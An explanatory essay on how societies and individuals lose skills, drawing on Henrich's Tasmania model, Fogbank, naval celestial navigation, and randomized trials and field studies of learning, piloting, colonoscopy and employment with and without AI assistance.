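The losses accumulate because each generation starts from the best work of the one before. Eventually the nets are so poor that people prefer some simpler way of fishing. A gifted person may reinvent the good net, but too few others learn to make it well enough to preserve the technique. This happens even though everyone in the model behaves sensibly by copying the best person available.

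### Tasmania after the seas rose

Henrich wanted to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By one estimate, about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich halved this number because men and women did different work, then excluded children and older people who were unlikely to take up new crafts, which left about 800 learners for any one skill.

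The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal people 200 kilometres to the north, across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians had also stopped making some things their ancestors made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. By 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones disappear from sites all over the island at about the same time, and when European visitors later offered Tasmanians fish, they refused it with disgust.

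Their stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer. Henrich counts this in favour of his model, because a small population can keep improving a simple craft while losing a complicated one. He assumes that people everywhere are equally able and differ only in how many others they can learn from, whereas European writers had treated the small range of tools as a sign of inferior minds.

Some of the evidence is uncertain. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Nobody knows whether the Tasmanians lost several other tools or never had them.

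Henrich's best evidence is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder than Tasmania but offered similar food. The people there hunted with bows, barbed spears and nets, and sewed capes, leggings and moccasins, so a cold, wet island does not by itself make such equipment useless. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with the mainland.

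### Was anything lost?

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, the anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) replied that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. He thought people usually lose a skill because they have changed how they get food or adopted other technology, and seldom because they run out of experts to copy. The loss of a technique is evidence of decline only if people would have benefited from keeping it. Few office workers today can shoe a horse, for example, and most are no worse off for it. Whether people would have benefited is hard to establish when they lived 4,000 years ago.

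Read also objected that nobody can find and copy the most skilled person on an entire island. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, replied that assuming learners can do this works against his own conclusion. If they can reach only the best person nearby, the effective *N* is smaller and skills are lost more easily. He also gave evidence that Tasmanian groups were in contact with one another. After Europeans brought dogs, hunting with them spread quickly across the island, and one kind of stone turns up in many places far from its quarry.

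*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, by Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), reports that simulations show no link between population size and skill if children learn only from their parents or copy whatever most people do. Fieldwork in small societies suggests that parents are the main teachers. Henrich had allowed for this by letting some learners copy their parents and the rest copy the best practitioner. In that version, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether enough people copied someone more skilled than their parents, which nobody can observe for prehistoric Tasmania.

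Vaesen and colleagues also point out that skill depends on practice. A group that has lost its best net-makers can spend more time learning, accept catching 90 fish a day instead of 100, or trade with its neighbours. In Henrich's account, such a group can only switch to something easier.

Their most damaging objection concerns the bone tools. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that a bone point is easy to make: one breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Afterwards Tasmanians still wove baskets, built canoes and taught their children long songs and stories, all of which are surely harder to learn. A shortage of learners should have destroyed these skills first. (The canoes show how much depends on the describer. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes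 had to swim beside and pull.)

The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested whether larger populations have more complex tools while also considering another possible cause, such as a risky environment. Only two found that they do, and both studied people who grew at least some of their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found the effect among 40 farming and herding groups. It is some of the best evidence for the theory, although Collard is one of the theory's leading critics. But larger societies also have more specialists, who get better because they practise more, and this could produce the same pattern without the copying that Henrich describes.

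Henrich showed that when people learn a skill from its best practitioners but copy them badly, the group can lose the skill without choosing to. The evidence that this happened in Tasmania is weak.

### Kayaks and computer games

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of loss. In the first half of the nineteenth century there were probably fewer than 200 of them, and they had no kayaks, no bows and none of the pronged fishing spears that other Inuit used. They later told the explorer Knud Rasmussen that a sickness had killed their old people. The young did not know how to build kayaks, and they had buried the old kayaks with their owners. In the 1860s a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island reached them after a journey of several years and taught them to make kayaks and bows again.

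The experts apparently died all at once, whereas Henrich's model describes a slow decline. Writers often place the epidemic in the 1820s, but the British explorer John Ross reported that the group already had no boats when he met them in 1818. Read's kind of explanation may account for part of the loss, because in colder centuries the sea was frozen for more of the year and kayaks were less useful. Still, the Polar Inuit took up kayaks again as soon as someone showed them how to build one, so they had probably been worse off without them.

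Experiments can separate the effect of group size from the effects of climate and disease. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first showed the players how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. On each of 15 turns, a player chose one of the two to make, received a score for it, and could look at what other group members had done. In larger groups, the designs deteriorated less and players improved them more often. Larger groups were also more likely to keep both tools in use.

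The experiment supports the basic mechanism, because the researchers set the group sizes and nothing else differed systematically between groups. But a result from a group of 16 students doesn't show whether a real craft needs 60 learners or 600. An earlier experiment with paper aeroplanes found no advantage in having more people to copy, perhaps because a paper aeroplane is simple enough to work out alone.

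### Fogbank

Large modern states can also forget how to make things. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's working life by replacing ageing parts. It needed new Fogbank, which the United States had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process. Almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and workers had dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

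The agency recognised the danger from the start and had a reasonable plan. It would build a new factory early enough to allow two years of trial runs, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute. It failed to carry out most of this plan. The factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003, when it moved the money to other weapons, and only partly resumed it the following year. It also dropped the substitute early on because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

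In March 2007, six months before the first renewed warhead was due, the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue did not solve them in time, and the first warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. That total doesn't include the new factory, which the agency had always planned to build. The Navy also had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads.

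Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear parts, explained the fault later in 2009 in the journal article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. In the 1980s, one of the raw materials had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the modern process removed it. Better records would have helped, but the original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or told their successors.

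Some people took the affair as a sign that the country was losing its nuclear expertise as the Cold War generation retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, replied that the auditors had described bad management, not lost expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argued that the agency only had to give the problem some priority. The country had lost the expertise, but bad management turned a recoverable loss into a year's delay. It also had good conditions for recovering the expertise, with a pilot plant, samples from old warheads to compare with, three national laboratories and plenty of money.

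### Navigating by the stars

Before satellite navigation, sailors found their position far from land by celestial navigation. They measured the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant and looked up the results in tables. Satellites do this faster and more accurately, and the US Navy gradually stopped teaching the older method. Its university training programme dropped the subject in 2000. The Naval Academy removed it in 2006, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), although the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the full course had ended in the late 1990s. The Navy also ended training in the fleet in 2006.

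Officers then began to worry that an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. One of the Academy's instructors told the newspaper that "there's no backup". Arneson, a naval officer, adds that an ordinary electrical fault is a more likely cause of trouble. The Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, and the Academy resumed teaching in the summer of 2015. Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) reported that, after this gap in training, hardly anyone in one class of future officers had ever fixed a position by the stars.

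Restoring celestial navigation to the curriculum took little class time. The Naval Academy fitted three hours into an existing course, with homework and tests from a standard textbook, and nearly 600 midshipmen a year got some practice on summer cruises. Three hours is enough to explain the principle, but probably not to teach someone to find a ship's position from a rolling deck. The Navy's school for surface officers in Newport, Rhode Island, spends 26 hours on the subject, including practice with a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator.

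Reviving the course was cheap mainly because other people had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors (Captain Timothy Tisch, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*) shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its course. Travellers from Baffin Island had helped the Polar Inuit in much the same way. The makers of Fogbank were unlikely to get such help from outside the United States, because governments keep such materials secret.

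### If AI did the work

If AI took over a profession, fewer people would practise it and beginners would have fewer experts to copy. Henrich's formula suggests that this might do no visible harm for a long time. Suppose a country has 20,000 engineers who can check the design of a bridge without AI, and that the skill has a difficulty of 8, so sustaining it takes 1,674 people. With 20,000 engineers, the average skill rises by 2.48 points a generation. If the country loses nine tenths of them, progress slows, but the skill still rises by 0.18 points a generation. If the number then halves to 1,000, the skill starts to decline by about half a point a generation.

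These numbers are only illustrative, and the objection about specialists applies especially to modern professions. A thousand people who work at something full time and read one another's work may keep up a skill that ten thousand occasional practitioners would lose. It then matters whether the remaining specialists do the work themselves or merely approve what AI has done, since those who stop practising may lose their skill too.

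Written records and video change the model more fundamentally, because learners no longer need a living master. Suppose every generation learns from the same film of a master whose skill is 20 points, with *α* at 7 and *β* at 1 as before. The average learner in each generation reaches about 13.6 points, however few learners there are. Without the film, a group of 100 learners would lose another 1.8 points every generation. A good record therefore turns a continuing decline into a single drop, if it contains what matters and somebody can still follow it. The surviving records of Fogbank did not meet either condition very well.

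An AI teacher could teach better than a film, because it can answer questions and correct a learner's mistakes. In the model, this would reduce *α*. If *α* fell from 8 to 6, the number of people needed would fall from 1,674 to 227. But if everyone had the same teacher, they would probably try fewer different things, which would reduce *β*. If *β* fell from 1 to 0.75, the ratio of *α* to *β* would return to 8, and the number of people needed would return to 1,674. The teacher could still prevent a decline by always teaching from the same high standard, as the film does, but people would then depend on AI to preserve the skill they wanted in case AI failed. Keeping a separate copy of the teacher on computers that didn't share the main system's faults would reduce that risk.

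The loss of skills to AI might also be more widespread than the loss of the kayak or the sextant. The Polar Inuit and the US Navy recovered their skills from people who had never given them up. If every navy, hospital and engineering firm in the world handed the same work to AI within a decade or two, there might be no one left to relearn it from. It would then be important for a few institutions to maintain the old methods, even at some expense. They would also have to produce finished work with them from time to time, because the nuclear agency believed it could still make Fogbank and discovered its mistake only when it tried.

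## Experiments on people who lose their AI help

The surest way to find out whether people can manage without AI is to take it away, and researchers have done this on a small scale since 2023. They usually split people into two groups at random, let one group use AI while both practise a task, and then test everyone without AI. Because the split is random, the groups should be about equally able at the start, so a large difference in their final scores is probably due to the AI.

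A survey can't establish whether using AI makes people dependent on it. If students who often use chatbots do badly in exams, the chatbots may have harmed them, or they may use chatbots because they were already struggling. Surveys also tend to record how people manage while they have AI, when someone who relies on it but could manage without it can look the same as someone who couldn't.

### A chatbot in the mathematics class

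One of the largest trials involved nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the pupils practised on set problems. They then sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a version set up to give hints but not the answer. The scores below allow for the pupils' earlier grades.

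| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower in the exam than those who had never had AI (5.4 points below that group's average of 32.1). Pupils who had practised with the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI, even though their scores fell by 33 points between practice and exam, twice the fall in the plain chatbot group. A steep fall after the AI is removed mainly shows how much the AI was contributing, so finding out whether people learned less requires comparing them with a group that never had it.

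Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mostly used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The most common message was "What is the answer?" They found no clear sign that the chatbot's mistakes had misled pupils. It answered only 51 percent of the practice problems correctly, but pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems where it tended to make logical mistakes on the matching practice problem. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes one possible source of harm but makes copying more attractive.

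The pupils misjudged the effects, so a survey of them would not have revealed a problem. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Giving up sooner

People who lose AI help can also do worse because they stop trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

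| Final three problems | Solved, never had AI | Solved, lost AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so the AI group probably kept more weak solvers. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

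The evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing AI is fairly good, but the evidence that they give up more is weaker. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping problems, and people who have just lost a helper may simply be annoyed. They had probably missed some practice and become less willing to make an effort, since adults don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Nobody tested them again the next day, so the effect may have worn off by then.

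### Programmers and a new library

Programmers often have to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code, on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

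The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group saved little time, because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

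With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience, so the result isn't only about beginners. Programmers also still need debugging skills to check code written by AI.

In trial runs before the main study, about 35 percent of the people Shen and Tamkin had asked to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so even after explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

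How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Programmers who let it write or repair everything averaged below 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants in both studies chose how to use AI, and the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. The Turkish trial is better evidence on this point because the researchers decided which pupils got hints.

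### When AI helps people learn

AI doesn't always reduce what people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test afterward without ChatGPT, students who had been allowed to use the ordinary version for the essay task scored about 63 percent, while the others scored 56 percent. A week later they were still ahead, by 54 percent to 50.

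The second gap is less certain. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group. Leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the first effect. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

The table compares the trials using standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. A difference of −0.45 means that the average person who had practised with AI would rank about 33rd from the bottom among 100 people who had not. A difference of +0.28 means they would rank about 61st from the bottom.

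| Trial | Effect of AI on later scores without it |
|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | +0.21 |

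Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier studies and found an average benefit of 0.19. Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use whatever chatbot they have. Still, it rules out the simple claim that AI makes people learn less.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the fractions experiments, the final test required people to do exactly what the AI had been doing for them. The Middlebury test covered facts and ideas, which ChatGPT could explain but students still had to absorb themselves. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They might have done worse on a test of essay-writing technique, although the essays they wrote without AI a week later were rated slightly better than the other students'.

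Existing skill may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were good and learn from them. If this pattern is common, AI would widen the gap between people who learned their trade before it arrived and those who came later.

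### What a good AI tutor does

Several purpose-built AI tutors have improved learning. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class, with the order varying between students. They learned more from the tutor in less time. According to KQED, the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and the lecturer, Gregory Kestin, gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

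*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi in which 165 pupils at five British schools got help with mathematics by chat. Pupils helped by Google's LearnLM model went on to solve 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those helped by human tutors alone. Tutors praised the model for asking Socratic questions that made pupils reflect. Both companies had an interest in the result. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found gains in GCSE science among pupils using an AI tutor, but the tutor's maker paid for the study. The paper calls its evidence preliminary because some pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short.

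The good tutors make the learner attempt the work, and the people who set them up supply correct solutions or notes on common mistakes so that the explanations are reliable. The Turkish hint-giving tutor had both features, so we can't tell from its results which mattered more. It also only prevented a loss, whereas the Harvard tutor produced a gain, possibly because the Turkish pupils had just had a lesson on the topic from a teacher, while the Harvard tutor was teaching new material.

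Surgical training is a purer example of AI that leaves the work to the learner. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, medical students practised removing a simulated brain tumour, with software giving feedback on their technique. The software could not operate for them, so they had nothing to copy. Their performance improved, and they carried the skill over to a more realistic operation. A later review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four such studies with 268 participants. It found that AI tutoring had a small advantage over expert teaching, but rated the evidence as low-certainty.

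A school can therefore give pupils AI without making them worse at mathematics, provided they don't use an ordinary chatbot at home. But employers pay for finished work, so they have little reason to buy a tool that makes staff struggle first, especially if their competitors don't buy one.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

None of the programmers who did badly on the Trio quiz knew Trio before, and the Turkish pupils were still learning their topics. These trials therefore mostly show people failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. Carvalho described this danger for students who expect machines to do the work. The difference matters for recovery, because someone who once had a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it.

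The trials show how AI affected particular people over minutes to months. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend twenty years with or without AI, and the effect over a career can't be calculated by scaling up the effect of fifteen minutes. People might adapt and learn to practise more, or the effects of missed practice might accumulate.

Experiments that compare individuals within one school also can't measure effects that pass from one generation to the next, because they leave the rest of society unchanged. The Turkish pupils had teachers who had learned mathematics without AI and classmates who could explain things. If a whole generation had practised with the plain chatbot, the next one would have weaker teachers, much as net-makers in Henrich's model have only the previous generation's work to copy.

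A test score also can't show whether the lost skill still matters. If AI is always available and always right about fractions, people may no longer need to do them by hand. But the skill would still matter if it helped people learn algebra, or if they needed it to notice an AI system's mistakes.

### Pilots after years of automation

The best evidence on whether experts lose skills over many years comes from airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. The evidence on doctors who use AI in colonoscopies comes from observation in hospitals. In an early study in 1971, pilots learned to fly on instruments and were then kept from flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the dials and working the controls, held up well, but they became markedly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising faults.

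Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic systems off. Even so, the pilots made few serious errors when flying by hand.

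The pilots did much worse when they had to work out for themselves what the navigation computer normally worked out for them. Using radio beacons instead of the computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four never set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

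The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced faults. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. A similar failure contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

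This study had no randomly chosen comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation, and the 16 pilots had not taken the same test earlier, so some of them might always have been poor at diagnosing faults. The sample is also small, though an outside expert told Inside Science that it was reasonable given how expensive such simulators are. The findings are more convincing because they agree with the 1971 study, in which the researchers knew how well the pilots had flown before they stopped.

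Casner and colleagues asked pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when it was not. Those whose thoughts wandered most made the most navigation errors, though poor navigators may just be more distractible. Pilots could in principle keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does, but it is hard to keep watching a system that almost never fails. The study casts doubt on the idea that people will stay competent by supervising AI.

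### Rules that make pilots practise

Aviation regulators have long required pilots to keep practicing their skills. In the United States, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months without practice. Casner and colleagues trace this difference to early research on forgetting, which found that the mental skills of instrument flying fade faster.

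Automation created a gap in these rules, because a pilot can now work every week and hardly practise flying by hand. Bastani and colleagues mention that concern about this led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use the autopilot less. Since 2019 the agency has also required airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator at low speed, during an instrument departure and arrival, and after losing reliable airspeed readings. Some airlines encourage their crews to switch off the automation occasionally on ordinary flights.

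These rules are easier to impose than a similar rule for AI in offices would be. Every airline has to follow them, so none loses business to a rival that skips the training. Passengers and airlines also have an obvious interest in avoiding crashes, while a law firm whose staff slowly forget how to draft a contract may not notice for years.

*Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, a Dutch study that trained 38 beginners to steer a simulated aircraft, notes that regulators still lack a scientific basis for deciding how much practice is enough. The kind of practice also matters. In the Boeing simulator, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

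Casner and colleagues also warned that their reassuring result about hand-flying applies only to pilots who had first learned it thoroughly. All 16 pilots in the study had trained extensively without an autopilot. If airlines cut that early training because the computer does the flying anyway, later pilots would never develop the skill that occasional practice is meant to maintain.

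## What is seen so far in workplaces and research

Few employers outside aviation test their staff without the machines they normally use, so most evidence about AI at work comes from records kept for other reasons, such as hospital reports, payrolls and software change logs. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real jobs over months or years. But AI use was rarely assigned at random, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the same time.

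### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that experts may lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

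The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so they were not still learning. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the software may become less focused when they work without it.

Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025),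 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap.

The examinations with AI also suggest that lost skill was not the whole story. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, which was more than they found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4 percent they had found before the software arrived. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the patients or the pace of work had changed. (The gap between 25.3 and 28.4 percent is also small enough to be due to chance.)

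*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
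| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors, who did worse without AI, were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

That is possible, but the experienced Norwegians did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treated the Polish result as a signal from a single study that others still need to test, which seems fair.

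Some longer-term evidence comes from older software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike the Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot, these accountants lost skills they once had.

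### Go players who improved

Professional players of the board game Go have improved since computers overtook them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a later version an Elo rating of 5,185, while no person has passed 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would beat that version about once in 1,600 games.

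Researchers judge a move by using a program to estimate how much worse it is than the best move available. According to Scientific American, the quality of human play was fairly uniform for 66 years before 2016–17, then began to rise. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports a gain of about two percentage points in less than two years after a strong free program appeared in 2017. Younger players gained the most.

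Programs also score the moves, so players could score higher just by memorising the moves that programs choose. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) tested this by excluding every human move that matched the program's choice, and the remaining moves still improved sharply. The review also reports that players with access to the program improved significantly, while players in the Korean army who had no access did not, so AI was probably the cause.

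Go players study with AI between matches but have to play the matches alone, so a good move the AI shows them helps only if they can find it again by themselves. The Polish doctors had the software's suggestions while they worked, and the Turkish pupils had the chatbot's answers. Most jobs are more like the doctors', because staff can keep using AI while they work.

The players also became more skilled as they became less necessary, since nobody needs a professional to find the best move any more. Professionals still earn a living because spectators want to watch people play.

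### Whether employers need fewer people

AI has reduced the human work some tasks require. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual breast screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. With AI, the reading work fell by 44 percent and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

In another trial in the same review, doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of GPT-4's good advice. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that supervising AI will remain human work, since doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. But the test did not involve examining or talking to patients.

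Time saved on a task doesn't show that jobs are disappearing, because a hospital that needs fewer hours for mammograms may give its radiologists other work. The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites the study's November 2025 version, in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to other work, while older workers' employment had not changed. In the August 2026 update, the young workers were 19 percent behind their peers, although the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

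A relative gap in employment doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people. If the unexposed occupations grow to 1,050 and the exposed ones shrink to 850, the gap is 19 percent. The gap is also 19 percent if the unexposed occupations grow to 1,200 and the exposed ones shrink to 972, but then the exposed occupations have lost only 28 jobs instead of 150.

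Remote work could explain part of the gap. Most of the exposed jobs are computer work, so people can do many of them from home. Beginners learn less when they rarely sit beside experienced colleagues, and a firm used to remote staff can more easily hire an experienced person somewhere cheaper. Employers might therefore have hired fewer beginners in these occupations even without AI. But the first version of the Stanford study also found the gap in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

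Most firms still make little or no use of AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). The survey counts a shop that used a chatbot to write one advertisement the same as a bank whose AI answers every customer. It also counts firms, not workers, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so more than 22 percent of employees may work for a firm that uses it.

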